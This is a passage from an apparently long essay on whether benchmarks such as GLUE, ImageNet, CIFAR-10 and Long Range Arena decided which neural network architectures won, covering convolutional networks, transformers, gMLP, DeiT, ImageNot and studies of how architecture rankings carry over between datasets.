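| Question types, TREC | 93.6 | 94.2 |
| News topics, AG News | 93.5 | 93.9 |

Most of these leads are weak evidence that one architecture is better. On TREC the gap is three questions out of 500. The table also compares one transformer with the best of three convolutional networks. Only the two toxicity tasks, with more than 200,000 test comments each, have enough data to rule out luck in the choice of examples. The two architectures seem about equally good at classifying a single text.

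On tasks with two texts, the transformer did much better than the convolutional network. Its accuracy on MultiNLI was about 84 percent, compared with 75 percent for the convolutional network. On SQuAD, where a model must find the answer to a question in a passage, the transformer scored about 90 and the convolutional network about 70. Tay and colleagues then added a single layer of attention between the texts to the convolutional network, and its accuracy on MultiNLI rose to about 83 percent.

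Their explanation for the original gap, that the two texts had no way to interact, is too strong. A filter seven words wide reaches three words to each side, so twelve layers reach 36 words to each side, enough to connect two ordinary sentences. The part of the network that writes the answer also still used attention to read the text. But the convolutional layers cannot search the whole text for a matching word, and the experiment with the extra layer suggests that this limitation caused most of the gap.

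gMLP gives cleaner evidence, because Liu and colleagues compared it with transformers at four sizes. When they trained it on text, the weights that mix positions turned into something like a convolution as long as the whole sequence. In this table, perplexity measures how badly a model predicts missing words, so lower is better. Each cell gives the transformer first and gMLP second:

| Weights (millions) | Perplexity | SST-2, one sentence (%) | MNLI, two sentences (%) |
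|---|---|---|---|
| 67 / 59 | 4.91 / 5.25 | 90.4 / 91.2 | 81.5 / 77.7 |
| 110 / 102 | 4.26 / 4.35 | 91.3 / 92.3 | 83.3 / 80.9 |
| 195 / 187 | 3.83 / 3.79 | 92.1 / 93.5 | 85.2 / 82.8 |
| 365 / 357 | 3.47 / 3.43 | 92.8 / 95.1 | 86.3 / 84.6 |

At every size, gMLP did better than the transformer on tasks with one input sentence and worse on tasks with two. At the two larger sizes it also predicted text slightly better, so its poor results on sentence pairs were not due to being a weaker language model overall. Adding a very small attention module again fixed those results, and gMLP then outperformed the transformer on every language task the group tried.

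Suppose that gMLP's 2.3-point lead on single sentences and the transformer's 1.7-point lead on pairs, both measured at the largest size, held for all tasks of each kind. On a benchmark with two single-sentence tasks and seven pair tasks, like GLUE, the transformer would win by 0.8 points on average. With seven single-sentence tasks and two pair tasks, gMLP would win by 1.4 points. The same change in the mix of tasks would also flip the order at the two middle sizes, but not at the smallest.

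These experiments show that the layout of a task can determine which architecture performs best. They may also help explain why convolutional variants did so badly on SuperGLUE, where most tasks also combine texts, such as a passage and a question. But the claim that different tasks would have encouraged convolutional language models is still an inference, and there is some evidence against it. Tay and colleagues mention that in 2019 convolutional models had beaten transformers on standard tests of translation and language modelling. Two years later, almost all pretrained models still used transformers, so either GLUE mattered far more than those other tests, or researchers preferred transformers for reasons unrelated to benchmarks.

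Anyone who liked convolutions could also have added one layer of attention and lost only a point on MultiNLI, so GLUE was a serious obstacle only to networks without any attention between the texts. Many people do need programs that compare texts, but GLUE's format is misleading for one important use, search. A search engine cannot run a large model on every pair of a query and a document, so it usually turns each text into numbers separately and compares those. Tay and colleagues expect convolutional networks to do well at this, but did not test it.

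### The Vision Transformer and the amount of data

The amount of training data also affected the comparison. One of Tay and colleagues' convolutional networks beat the transformer by 4.4 points with training on SST-2 alone. After pretraining both on web text, the same convolutional network was half a point behind.

The best-known example of such a reversal is the Vision Transformer. Unlike a convolutional network, it has almost no built-in assumptions about which parts of an image belong together. It receives a list of patches, each with a learned position marker. At the start of training, these markers contain no information about which patches are adjacent, so the network has to learn this from examples. Dosovitskiy and colleagues found that after training, nearby patches had similar markers and the markers reflected the rows and columns of the image.

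They pretrained the network on three collections of labelled photographs: the usual ImageNet, the full ImageNet with about 21,000 categories, and JFT-300M, which belongs to Google and is not public. These are the accuracies on the ordinary ImageNet benchmark afterwards:

| Pretraining data | Images | ViT-Base, 86 million weights (%) | ViT-Large, 307 million weights (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 1.3 million | 77.91 | 76.53 |
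| Full ImageNet | 14 million | 83.97 | 85.15 |
| JFT-300M | 303 million | 84.15 | 87.12 |

When trained on ImageNet alone, the Vision Transformer was a few percentage points less accurate than ResNets of similar size, and its large version was worse than its small one. With JFT-300M, the large version was clearly better than the small one, and the best Vision Transformer reached 88.55 percent accuracy, against 87.54 percent for the best ResNet trained on the same photographs. In a comparison across many model sizes, Vision Transformers needed a quarter to a half as much computation as ResNets to reach the same accuracy.

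The three collections also differ in their categories and kinds of photographs, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of quantity. Dosovitskiy and colleagues isolated it in a second experiment by training both architectures on random subsets of JFT-300M, with 9, 30 and 90 million photographs, and on the whole collection. A small Vision Transformer performed much worse than ResNet-50 with 9 million photographs but better with 90 million or more, although it needed slightly less computing time. The ranking of a larger pair of networks reversed in the same way. Only the number of photographs had changed, so this is direct evidence that dataset size can reverse the ranking of two architectures.

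The amount of data at which the Vision Transformer overtakes the ResNets is less certain. The researchers kept the training settings the same throughout, and their only extra protection against overfitting on the smaller sets was to stop training early, when accuracy on held-out images was best. The Vision Transformer still overfitted more than the ResNets did. The researchers conclude that transformers "do not generalize well when trained on insufficient amounts of data", but they had tried only a few ways of training them on a small dataset.

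### A better training recipe

Two months later, Touvron and colleagues showed how much the training method mattered. They trained the Base version of the Vision Transformer on ImageNet alone, without changing its layers, and called the result DeiT, for data-efficient image transformer.

The recipe makes each photograph go further. A program distorts the photographs at random, blends two of them together with their labels, pastes a rectangle from one into another, and erases random areas. It shows several altered copies of a photograph together, and it skips random layers of the network during training. These are some results for networks that used no other photographs:

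| Network | Weights (millions) | Input width (pixels) | Top-1 accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152, convolutional | 60 | 224 | 78.3 |
| ViT-Base, original recipe | 86 | 384 | 77.9 |
| DeiT-Base | 86 | 224 | 81.8 |
| DeiT-Base | 86 | 384 | 83.1 |
| RegNetY-16GF, convolutional, similar recipe | 84 | 224 | 82.9 |
| EfficientNet-B7, convolutional | 66 | 600 | 84.3 |

At the same input size, the new recipe raised the transformer's accuracy by 5.2 points. The fairest convolutional network to compare it with is RegNetY-16GF, which has almost the same number of weights. Touvron and colleagues trained it with similar methods, and it was still 1.1 points more accurate than DeiT at 224 pixels. The transformer had become competitive with convolutional networks trained only on ImageNet, but it had not overtaken them when it was trained on the same data.

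DeiT overtook many convolutional networks after learning from one through distillation, in which a network trains on the answers of another network, its teacher, as well as on the labels. With RegNetY-16GF as its teacher, much longer training and 384-pixel images, DeiT reached 85.2 percent accuracy. A convolutional teacher with 80.0 percent accuracy produced a better student than a transformer teacher with 81.8 percent. Touvron and colleagues think the student picks up some of the convolutional network's assumptions about images, which would explain the result, but they did not establish this directly.

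They also removed parts of the recipe one at a time. With both kinds of mixing between photographs removed, accuracy at 224 pixels fell from 81.8 to 75.8 percent. With stochastic gradient descent, the usual method for training ResNets, it fell to 74.5 percent, below the 76.2 percent of ResNet-50, which has less than a third as many weights. Without the erased areas, training failed and accuracy was 4.3 percent. The researchers did not readjust the other settings after each change, so some of these losses may be avoidable. Still, someone who put a transformer into a training program written for ResNets could easily have concluded that the transformer was a bad architecture.

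gMLP benefited from a similar recipe. Liu and colleagues trained it on ImageNet alone and got 81.6 percent, almost the same as DeiT, although gMLP has no attention at all. Its filters learned to respond mainly to nearby patches and to do much the same thing everywhere in the image, which is roughly what a convolutional network does from the start. So when each input is a single image, attention seems to bring little advantage at this scale, just as it brought none on single sentences.

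### Transformers on CIFAR-10

CIFAR-10 has far fewer images than ImageNet, and they are only 32 by 32 pixels, so each would contain just four of the usual 16-by-16 patches. Touvron and colleagues therefore enlarged the images to 224 by 224 pixels before training DeiT on them. This adds no detail, but each original pixel now covers a 7-by-7 square, so a patch contains little more than 2 by 2 original pixels, like the patches in Cordonnier's model.

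Trained from scratch on the enlarged CIFAR-10 images, DeiT reached 97.5 percent accuracy and RegNetY-16GF 98.0 percent. A transformer can therefore come close to a convolutional network with only 50,000 training images. But DeiT went through the training set up to 7,200 times, so that it would process about as many images as in a full ImageNet run, which takes 53 hours on eight GPUs. That is far too long for the quick experiments that people usually run on CIFAR-10.

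A researcher who tested ideas on CIFAR-10 in the usual way, with small images and short training runs, would therefore probably have rejected the Vision Transformer. This is an inference, because the DeiT experiment did not include a short run. The experiment does show that the number of images was not the only obstacle. The input format and the habit of training briefly were also obstacles, and researchers could change both without changing the dataset.

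More recent work treats the choice between convolution and attention as a matter of degree. Kang (2026), in *Interpolation between Convolution and Attention via K-Nearest Neighbors*, an undergraduate thesis at Bowdoin College, describes both as ways of choosing neighbours and combining their values. Convolution uses the positions closest in the image, while attention uses those with the most similar content. A layer can also fall between the two, for example by combining only the k most similar positions.

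Kang tested such layers on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (which has 100 classes) and ImageNet. Adding them to two kinds of convolutional network improved accuracy. In a Vision Transformer, they did better than both full attention and sparse attention, which compares each token with only some of the others. Kang suspects that limiting the choice of neighbours protects against overfitting. That would fit the earlier evidence that full attention is at a disadvantage when data are scarce. But ImageNet differs from the two CIFAR datasets in image size, number of images and number of classes, so comparing results across them cannot show whether image size alone changes the best mixture of convolution and attention. The study is also one student's work, and other groups have yet to test the idea at a larger scale.

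### How long ImageNet held the Vision Transformer back

Researchers introduced the transformer for translation in 2017, and more than three years passed before one did well on ImageNet without training on other photographs. The benchmark was not the only cause of that delay. Researchers first had to think of dividing images into large patches, and training a network with 86 million weights took a lot of computing power.

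The training recipe gives a better estimate of the avoidable delay. Touvron and colleagues mainly used existing techniques for convolutional networks. One of the newest, the RandAugment method of distorting photographs, dates from September 2019. A group that wanted to train a transformer on ImageNet could therefore have matched DeiT's result about a year earlier. Nobody tried this, so the estimate is based only on the dates.

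Once the Vision Transformer had succeeded on larger datasets, researchers made it competitive on ImageNet in only two months. Without the earlier success, they would probably have had little reason to spend weeks improving the training recipe, because on ImageNet alone the original model had scored slightly below ResNet-152, a smaller network from 2015. Dosovitskiy and colleagues had access to 303 million private photographs, and training their largest model took the equivalent of 2,500 days on a single core of Google's TPU chips.

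Even without the private collection, ViT-Large reached 85 percent when trained on the full ImageNet, which was public and had contained about 14 million photographs for years. Dosovitskiy and colleagues estimate that anyone could repeat this training in about 30 days on a rented machine with eight TPU cores. The usual benchmark covered less than a tenth of the photographs, so researchers who followed it had no reason to find out how training on the rest would change their results.

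With ImageNet's 1.3 million photographs and similar training methods, the convolutional network was still slightly better than DeiT, so the benchmark ranked them correctly for that amount of data. It would have been a mistake to assume that the same network would also be better with ten or two hundred times as much data. The Vision Transformer was not dismissed on that basis because a large company tested it on more data. An architecture that also needed more data but was never tested on it would have been known, at most, for a disappointing score on ImageNet.

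## Do architecture rankings carry over to other datasets?

The Vision Transformer overtook convolutional networks when researchers trained both on more photographs. A benchmark can also differ from ImageNet in what its pictures show, where they come from or how many classes they have. Several groups have tested whether such differences change how architectures rank, and their results seem at first to contradict each other. One group found that nine well-known architectures ranked in the same order on ImageNet and on a dataset built to be as unlike it as possible. Another found datasets on which architectures that did well on ImageNet tended to do badly.

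### Datasets as closed worlds

In 2011, Antonio Torralba and Alexei Efros examined how well popular image datasets represented the visual world. They trained a program to guess which of 12 datasets a picture came from. It was right 39 percent of the time, compared with 8 percent for random guessing, so each dataset had a recognisable look.

They described three kinds of dataset bias. Selection bias comes from how the makers choose pictures, for instance through a search engine that returns some kinds more often than others. Capture bias comes from photographers, who tend to show an object from the same few angles. Negative set bias comes from the pictures that do not show the object. If those pictures show only animals, a program trained to recognise cars may never learn to tell cars from vans. Tuggener, Schmidhuber and Stadelmann (2021), in *Is it enough to optimize CNN architectures on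 ImageNet?*, summarise the danger that Torralba and Efros saw, which is that researchers come to treat objects as important because they are in a dataset, when their importance should have been the reason for including them.

ImageNet was far larger and more varied than the datasets of 2011, but it also has a recognisable look. In *What Makes ImageNet Look Unlike LAION*, Shirali and Hardt rebuilt it from captioned web pictures, choosing each picture by its caption alone. Models trained on ImageNet did much worse on the new version. They think this is because people looked at each picture before accepting it into ImageNet, which favours stereotypical views of an object. A caption contains much less information than the picture, so choosing by caption lets more unusual views through.

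Such biases lower a model's accuracy on other data. They affect the choice of architecture only if some architectures lose more than others.

### New test pictures for old datasets

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, rebuilt the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet test sets, changing as little as they could. Hardt cites these new test sets as evidence that rankings are stable. For CIFAR-10, they took 2,000 pictures from Tiny Images, which was still available, and two of the researchers did the work that paid students had done for the original. For ImageNet, they took 10,000 photographs uploaded to Flickr in roughly the same years as the originals and hired Mechanical Turk workers to check them. They then tested more than 30 existing models on the new CIFAR-10 pictures and more than 60 on the new ImageNet ones.

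Every model did worse, on CIFAR-10 by 3 to 15 percentage points, but the old accuracy predicted the new one closely. In percent, the relationships were

CIFAR-10: new = 1.69 × old − 72.7

ImageNet: new = 1.11 × old − 20.2

Two CIFAR-10 models with old accuracies of 95 and 97 percent would therefore have new ones of about 87.9 and 91.2 percent, so the gap between them would grow from 2 points to 3.4. These are some of the ImageNet results:

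| Model | Old accuracy (%) | New accuracy (%) | Old rank | New rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PNASNet, large | 82.9 | 72.2 | 1 | 3 |
| NASNet-A, large | 82.5 | 72.2 | 4 | 1 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3 | 67.0 | 21 | 21 |
| DenseNet-161 | 77.1 | 65.3 | 30 | 30 |
| VGG-19 | 74.2 | 61.9 | 43 | 44 |
| AlexNet | 56.5 | 44.0 | 64 | 64 |
| Fisher vectors, hand-designed features | 35.1 | 24.1 | 65 | 65 |

The leader changed, but the new accuracies at the top are too close for the change to mean much. With 10,000 pictures, each accuracy has a margin of error of about 0.9 percentage points.

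Accuracy probably dropped because small differences in how people picked the photographs made the new test pictures slightly harder. Another plausible cause is that researchers had tuned their models to the old pictures over the years. If that were the cause, the newest models should have lost the most accuracy because they had the most tuning behind them, but they lost the least. Recht and colleagues could also bring the ImageNet accuracies almost back to their old level by keeping only the easiest candidate pictures.

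The models ranked in the same order after this change, but the change was mild because the classes, source, labelling procedure and trained weights all stayed the same. The experiment could not show which architectures would have done best if researchers had spent the decade training on other images.

### A dataset made to be unlike ImageNet

Testing whether architecture rankings carry over requires training the architectures again on different data. Salaudeen and Hardt (2024), in *ImageNot*, did this with a dataset that matches ImageNet in size but has little else in common with it. They started from LAION-5B, a public collection of more than five billion web pictures with captions. They listed the WordNet nouns that occur in the captions and removed those that ImageNet uses or that have too few pictures. They then used the language model RoBERTa to compare the captions with each noun's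 dictionary definition. They kept 1,000 nouns with close matches, such as "cleats" and "batter", and 1,000 training pictures for each.

Nobody checked the labels, so many are wrong. RoBERTa was trained only on text, so it could not favour pictures that resembled ImageNet's. An image model still had some influence, because LAION's makers had used one, CLIP, to discard pictures that did not match their captions.

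The first version of the study compared six convolutional architectures: AlexNet, VGG, ResNet, DenseNet, EfficientNet and ConvNeXt. The revised version, published in a journal in 2026, covers nine, including a Vision Transformer. Salaudeen and Hardt trained each architecture from scratch on ImageNot.

The researchers knew the ImageNet ranking, so they might unconsciously have kept adjusting a model until it reached its expected rank. To prevent this, they fixed the tuning rules in advance. They would tune only a few settings, mainly the size of the training steps, and try the same options for every architecture. Each architecture got the same number of training runs, four in the 2024 version. The researchers could add an option only if a model failed to train at all.

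The architectures ranked in the same order on ImageNot as on ImageNet. Accuracy was much lower on ImageNot, but the relative gains were similar. From AlexNet to the best EfficientNet, accuracy rose from 57 to 85 percent on ImageNet and from about 40 to about 60 percent on ImageNot, a factor of about 1.5 in both cases. Salaudeen and Hardt conclude that scale and diversity may have been all that was special about ImageNet as a benchmark. They argue that the same architectures could have emerged if the field had adopted ImageNot instead.

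Nine architectures can be ranked in 362,880 different orders, so the match is not a coincidence. But these architectures are easy to tell apart, because they span a decade in which networks became much larger. AlexNet needs about 0.7 billion multiply-adds per image, and the largest EfficientNet in the comparison needs about 56 billion. Almost any large test on which bigger, newer networks do better would put most of them in the same order.

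ImageNot keeps ImageNet's thousand classes and its million or so training pictures, so results on it don't show how the architectures would rank with ten classes, or with the hundreds of millions of photographs that favoured the Vision Transformer. All nine architectures had already done well on ImageNet, so the comparison also leaves out any design that did poorly there.

### Five hundred designs at the same cost

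Tuggener and colleagues avoided the focus on famous networks by choosing designs at random. They used a family of convolutional networks called AnyNetX, which has fixed opening layers and a fixed final classifier. The four stages in between can vary, and each is a row of identical blocks like those of ResNet. For each stage, they randomly drew the number of blocks (up to 16), the width, or number of filters (up to 1,024), and two settings for how a block divides its work. They repeated this until they had 500 networks that each needed about 360 to 400 million multiply-adds per image, roughly a thirtieth of what ResNet-152 needs.

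The group trained all 500 from scratch on ImageNet and on eight other datasets. For each dataset they calculated Spearman's rank correlation between the networks' errors there and on ImageNet. The last column of this table gives the correlation with a reduced version of ImageNet that has a similar number of classes:

| Dataset | Images | Classes | Image width (pixels) | Correlation with ImageNet | Correlation with reduced ImageNet |
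|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insects | 63,000 | 291 | 296 | 0.967 | 0.950 |
| Skin lesions | 10,000 | 7 | 296 | 0.517 | 0.608 |
| Coral reefs | 43,000 | 9 | 312 | 0.476 | 0.811 |
| CIFAR-100 | 60,000 | 100 | 32 | 0.476 | 0.595 |
| Cracks in concrete | 40,000 | 2 | 227 | 0.001 | 0.106 |
| CIFAR-10 | 60,000 | 10 | 32 | −0.104 | 0.450 |
| Natural scenes | 25,000 | 6 | 150 | −0.380 | 0.186 |
| Power lines | 8,000 | 2 | 128 | −0.436 | 0.294 |

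If the errors follow roughly bell-shaped curves, a correlation of 0.967 means that about 92 percent of all pairs of networks rank in the same order on insects as on ImageNet. For power lines, the figure is only about 35 percent. Tuggener and colleagues conclude that choosing a design by its ImageNet score is worse than choosing at random for power lines, natural scenes and CIFAR-10. The zero correlation for concrete means little, because almost every network had an error below half a percent on that dataset, so there was hardly any difference to rank.

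The CIFAR-10 result matters most for the history of the field, because so many researchers tried out designs on CIFAR-10 before moving to ImageNet. It looked doubtful at first, since the networks had errors of 18 to 40 percent, while good networks of this type have 5 or 6. The group repeated the experiment twice, once with 200 passes through the data instead of 30, and once with first layers designed for small images. Both times the best errors fell below 10 percent, and the correlation with ImageNet dropped slightly further. They also trained two middling designs 250 times each on CIFAR-10, and the two sets of results hardly overlapped, so chance in training cannot explain the disagreement with ImageNet.

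### The number of classes

Insects, the dataset whose ranking of networks was most like ImageNet's, also has the most classes after ImageNet. To find out whether this was a coincidence, the group made smaller versions of ImageNet by keeping 100, 10, 5 or 2 randomly chosen classes, with their pictures unchanged. With 100 classes, the networks ranked almost as they did on the full ImageNet. With fewer classes the agreement weakened, and with two it practically disappeared.

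They then compared each of the eight datasets with the version of ImageNet that had the closest number of classes. The paper reports that the average correlation rose from 0.19 to 0.507, although the values in its table average 0.500. The correlation rose for every dataset except insects, where it was already nearly perfect.

Removing classes also removes pictures, so the cause might have been the smaller amount of data. To check this, the group made a version of ImageNet with all 1,000 classes but only ten pictures of each. Its architecture rankings matched those on CIFAR-10, natural scenes and power lines a little better than the full ImageNet's did, but far less well than the ten-class version's, so the number of classes was the main cause.

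No comparable experiment varied only the size of the pictures, but the table provides some indirect evidence. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 match in the number, size and source of their pictures, and differ mainly in how many classes they have. Their rankings correlate differently with those on ImageNet, at −0.104 for CIFAR-10 and 0.476 for CIFAR-100. The CIFAR-10 rankings also correlate moderately with those on ten-class ImageNet, although CIFAR-10 has tiny pictures and ImageNet has large ones. For this family of convolutional networks, the number of classes seems to have influenced the ranking more than the input size did.

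### Why depth and width changed places

The best 15 designs for ImageNet have few, narrow blocks in the first stage and more and wider blocks in each later stage. The best designs for power lines and natural scenes don't widen in this way and have only a few blocks in the last stage. For CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the best designs also widen from stage to stage, but they don't add more blocks in the later stages.

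To study this across all 500 networks, Tuggener and colleagues added up the number of blocks in each network and, separately, the widths of its stages. They then correlated both totals with the error. A positive number here means that a larger total goes with more mistakes:

| Version of ImageNet | Total depth and error | Total width and error |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 classes | −0.205 | −0.511 |
| 100 classes | −0.022 | −0.558 |
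| 10 classes | 0.249 | −0.457 |
| 5 classes | 0.510 | −0.338 |
| 2 classes | 0.425 | −0.179 |

Deeper networks did slightly better with a thousand classes but worse with ten or fewer. Wider networks did better throughout, but their advantage shrank as the number of classes fell. All the networks needed about the same amount of compute to run, so adding blocks meant making them narrower. Networks that rank higher on a dataset where depth helps can therefore rank lower on one where it hurts, which can make the correlation between results on the two datasets negative. On power lines, natural scenes and CIFAR-100, all the best networks had fewer than ten blocks, while the best ones for ImageNet had at least ten.

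The deeper networks also made more mistakes on the training pictures, so they were failing to learn those pictures rather than overfitting. They may have had too little training. Ten passes through ImageNet amount to 13 million pictures, while 20 passes through the power-line dataset amount to fewer than 160,000. The group tested this by training the five best and five worst networks five times as long on power lines and on natural scenes. The order stayed much the same, apart from one clear swap on power lines. That makes short training a less likely explanation, but even the longer runs on power lines used only about a sixteenth as many pictures as the ImageNet runs.

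Starting from weights trained on ImageNet had a larger effect. Errors on natural scenes and power lines fell drastically, and the rankings moved much closer to ImageNet's. For power lines, though, the correlation rose only to about zero, because nearly all the networks now did very well. So a company that starts from pretrained weights, as most do, would lose less by choosing its architecture from the ImageNet leaderboard than the original table suggests.

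### Datasets that people collected for a purpose

Fang, Kornblith and Schmidt (2023) studied that more usual situation in *Does progress on ImageNet transfer to real-world datasets?* They took 19 networks already trained on ImageNet and trained them further on six practical tasks, searching widely for good settings for each network. The networks ranged from AlexNet to ConvNeXt and included three vision transformers.

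Simon Kornblith, Jonathon Shlens and Quoc Le had run a similar study in 2019 and found that models that did better on ImageNet also did better on 12 other datasets. Fang and colleagues noticed that all 12 consisted of pictures from the web, often from the same search engines and photo sites as ImageNet. They chose six datasets of pictures collected for a practical purpose.

Across all 19 networks, higher ImageNet accuracy seemed to go with better results. Most of that trend came from the weakest networks. Among those above 70 percent on ImageNet, which roughly means VGG and everything after it, the gains were these, with every measure of success converted to a scale of 0 to 100:

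| Task | Classes | Training images | Gain for every 10 points on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proteins in microscope images | 28 | 22,582 | 2.9 |
| Animals in camera-trap photographs | 15 | 14,071 | 1.1 |
| Melanoma | 2 | 46,372 | 0.5 |
| Cassava leaf disease | 5 | 17,118 | 0.2 |
| Eye disease in diabetics | 5 | 2,930 | 0.1 |
| Land use in satellite images | 10 | 21,600 | 0.0 |

On four of the six tasks, the architectures that came after VGG improved results little or not at all. This is unsurprising for satellite images, because most networks were already more than 99 percent accurate. The eye-disease task, which comes from a Kaggle contest, is more informative because there was still room to improve. Scores on it rose with better training but not with a better ImageNet architecture. When Fang and colleagues used larger pictures, more training data and more random distortion of the pictures,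 scores rose by at least 0.03 on a scale where 1 is perfect. With these changes, ResNet-50 scored 0.896 and the much deeper ResNet-152 scored 0.890. One of the winning team's networks, of a type that Fang and colleagues had also tried, reached 0.927 with further changes to its training.

The result also depends on the metric. The melanoma contest scored models on how well they ranked dangerous growths above harmless ones. When the group looked at plain accuracy instead, models that did better on ImageNet had a clearer advantage.

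Fang and colleagues suggest that their results differ from the 2019 study's because the pictures come from different sources. Their six datasets are further from ImageNet than the web datasets are, by a standard measure of how much two sets of pictures differ. But distance alone does not predict which tasks benefit. Microscope images of proteins, which look nothing like ImageNet, showed the largest gain, while ordinary colour photographs of cassava leaves showed almost none. The two tasks with clear gains were also the two on which the networks had the most room for improvement, which may more simply explain part of the pattern.

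The group also found signs that the practical tasks rank networks similarly to one another, in an order that differs from ImageNet's. For four of the six tasks, a network's average result on the other five predicted its rank better than its ImageNet accuracy did. This is the best evidence in these studies that a benchmark made of practical tasks would have favoured somewhat different networks, but it comes from only 19 networks, all pretrained on ImageNet.

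### Why the studies disagree

All of these groups except Shirali and Hardt tested networks on CIFAR-10, which makes it possible to separate some of the causes. On CIFAR-10, Salaudeen and Hardt found nearly the same order as on ImageNet. A straight line through their results accounts for 93 percent of the variation in accuracy, and only ConvNeXt and EfficientNet changed places, by less than the margin of error. The studies that trained architectures on CIFAR-10 compare as follows:

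| | Trained from scratch | Pretrained on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Famous networks of very different ages and sizes | strong agreement with ImageNet (Salaudeen and Hardt) | strong agreement (Fang and colleagues) |
| Random designs at equal cost | slight disagreement, −0.104 (Tuggener and colleagues) | little change (Tuggener and colleagues) |

For CIFAR-10, the agreement depended heavily on the choice of networks and little on pretraining. The studies also differed in their training methods, so this isn't a controlled comparison, but there is a simple statistical reason to expect the choice of networks to matter.

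Suppose a network's accuracy on a dataset is the sum of a general quality, which helps it everywhere, and a part that depends on how well it suits that dataset. Let Q be the typical spread of general quality among the networks, and S the spread of the dataset-specific part. If the specific parts on two datasets are unrelated, the correlation between the accuracies is

Q² / (Q² + S²)

If Q is 8 points and S is 2, invented values that might suit a group of networks ranging from AlexNet to ConvNeXt, the correlation is 64/68, or 0.94. If the networks are close rivals and Q is only 1 point, the correlation falls to 1/5, or 0.2, even though the datasets are the same. The correlation in Fang and colleagues' data also falls when the weakest networks are left out.

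Even relabelling ImageNet has this effect. *Are we done with ImageNet?* (Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues, 2020) gave its pictures more careful labels and allowed several per picture. Among the weaker half of the models tested, each point of accuracy on the old labels corresponded to 0.86 points on the new ones. Among the stronger half the relationship was weaker, and several models matched the new labels more often than ImageNet's original labels did.

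The formula can't produce a negative correlation, however. That requires something that helps on one dataset and hurts on the other, as depth did in Tuggener's experiment. It also matters whether networks are compared at equal compute. For most of ImageNet's history, compute budgets grew, so designers could make networks deeper and wider at once. An engineer designing a network for a phone has to trade depth against width, and the benchmark's number of classes could determine the network's shape.

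This also helps resolve a disagreement about whether the number of classes matters. Fang and colleagues argue that it probably doesn't explain their results, because CIFAR-10 has only ten classes and still agreed strongly with ImageNet. Tuggener's group showed by direct experiment that it does matter. Both can be right, because having few classes changes which of several designs with equal compute is best when training starts from scratch, but doesn't make AlexNet better than ConvNeXt.

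The results from ImageNot and the practical tasks are harder to reconcile, because both studies used a wide range of well-known networks. ImageNot changed what the images showed but kept ImageNet's source (the web), number of images and number of classes. The practical tasks changed all of these at once, so nobody knows yet which change mattered. A useful next experiment would be to test the networks on a dataset of ImageNet's size made entirely of, say, medical or satellite images.

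### How far one can generalise from a ranking

In a paper first submitted in 2025, Freiesleben and Zezulka analyse what benchmark scores can justify, using ImageNet as a case study. They find that ImageNet rankings meet their conditions for generalising to other benchmarks, but accuracies do not. These conditions also require that scores on one metric are informative about the others. They therefore accept ImageNet as a measure of progress in image classification as long as people use it only to rank models.

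The case study's evidence for rankings includes the rebuilt test sets, the 2019 study of web datasets, Shirali and Hardt's caption-based version and ImageNot. It does not discuss the 500 random designs or the six practical tasks. Both belong in the assessment because its conclusion is meant to cover essentially every form of image classification, and by the case study's own method, including them should narrow that conclusion. Rankings of clearly different networks carry over to other large collections of web pictures, but rankings of closely matched networks that use equal compute often don't, particularly to datasets with few classes. On some practical tasks, good networks perform almost equally well.

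One remedy is to test on several datasets that differ in the ways that matter. Gusev and Zaytsev chose such datasets without looking at any model's results. They described each dataset by a list of numbers, picked one to start with, and repeatedly added the dataset furthest from all those already chosen. To reach a Spearman correlation of 0.9 with the ranking on the full set of datasets, a typical version of their methods needed five of the 112 datasets for time series, five or six datasets for language tasks and 15 for recommender systems.

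The approach works only if models rank similarly on datasets with similar descriptions. In a simulation where the descriptions carried no information about rankings, most of the approach's advantage over random choice disappeared. Gusev and Zaytsev did not test image datasets, but Tuggener's results suggest that any description of them should include the number of classes. Tuggener's group recommends the simpler step of reporting results on versions of ImageNet with different numbers of classes, just as researchers already report results for networks of several sizes.

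A selection can mostly preserve the order of the models and still misplace the best one. Gusev and Zaytsev also scored each selection by where it ranked the best model, giving 1 for first place, one half for second, and so on. On the language tasks, the selection method with the best rank correlation had an average correlation of about 0.96, compared with 0.93 for random choice. But its average score for ranking the best model was 0.44, compared with 0.64 for random choice.

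## Did a long-sequence benchmark favour state space models?

The pictures in those comparisons kept at least part of their two-dimensional layout, but in 2020 researchers at Google and DeepMind built a benchmark that gives the model a CIFAR-10 picture as a single line of grey pixels. Every transformer they tried did badly. A year later a state space model, an architecture that reads a sequence in order and keeps a running summary, beat those transformers by more than 25 points on average. This is the closest example of an input format drawing researchers towards a new architecture.

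### Six tasks and a line of pixels

Because attention is so expensive on long inputs, researchers had proposed many cheaper versions of the transformer by 2020. Each paper used its own tests, so nobody could tell which version was best. Tay, Dehghani and colleagues (2020), in *Long Range Arena*, compared ten of them on one suite. Three of these researchers went on to co-write "The Benchmark Lottery". They ruled out pretraining and altered copies of the training examples, partly so that scores would reflect the architecture and partly to keep the benchmark affordable. The suite has six tasks:

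| Task | What the model reads | Length (tokens) | What it must decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| ListOps | nested operations on digits, such as maximum or median | up to 2,000 | the result, from 0 to 9 |
| Text | a film review, one character at a time | up to 4,000 | whether the review is favourable |
| Retrieval | two research papers, one character at a time | 4,000 each | whether one cites the other |
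| Image | a CIFAR-10 picture in grey | 1,024 | which of ten classes it shows |
| Pathfinder | a 32 × 32 drawing of dashed curves | 1,024 | whether a curve joins two dots |
| Path-X | a 128 × 128 drawing of the same kind | 16,384 | whether a curve joins two dots |

To turn a picture into a sequence, a program lays its rows end to end. If the picture is W pixels wide, the pixel in row r and column c (counting from zero) goes to position

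p = W × r + c

Long Range Arena flattens each image into a sequence of pixels, row by row. In an image W pixels wide, the right-hand neighbour of the pixel at position p is at p + 1, but the pixel below it is at p + W, which is 32 steps away in the Image task and 128 in Path-X. The last pixel of one row comes directly before the first pixel of the next, although they are on opposite sides of the picture. The model isn't given W, so in the Image task it has to learn from examples that pixels 32 steps apart are vertical neighbours. Square filters or patches would supply much of this information, but the benchmark's rules forbid them.

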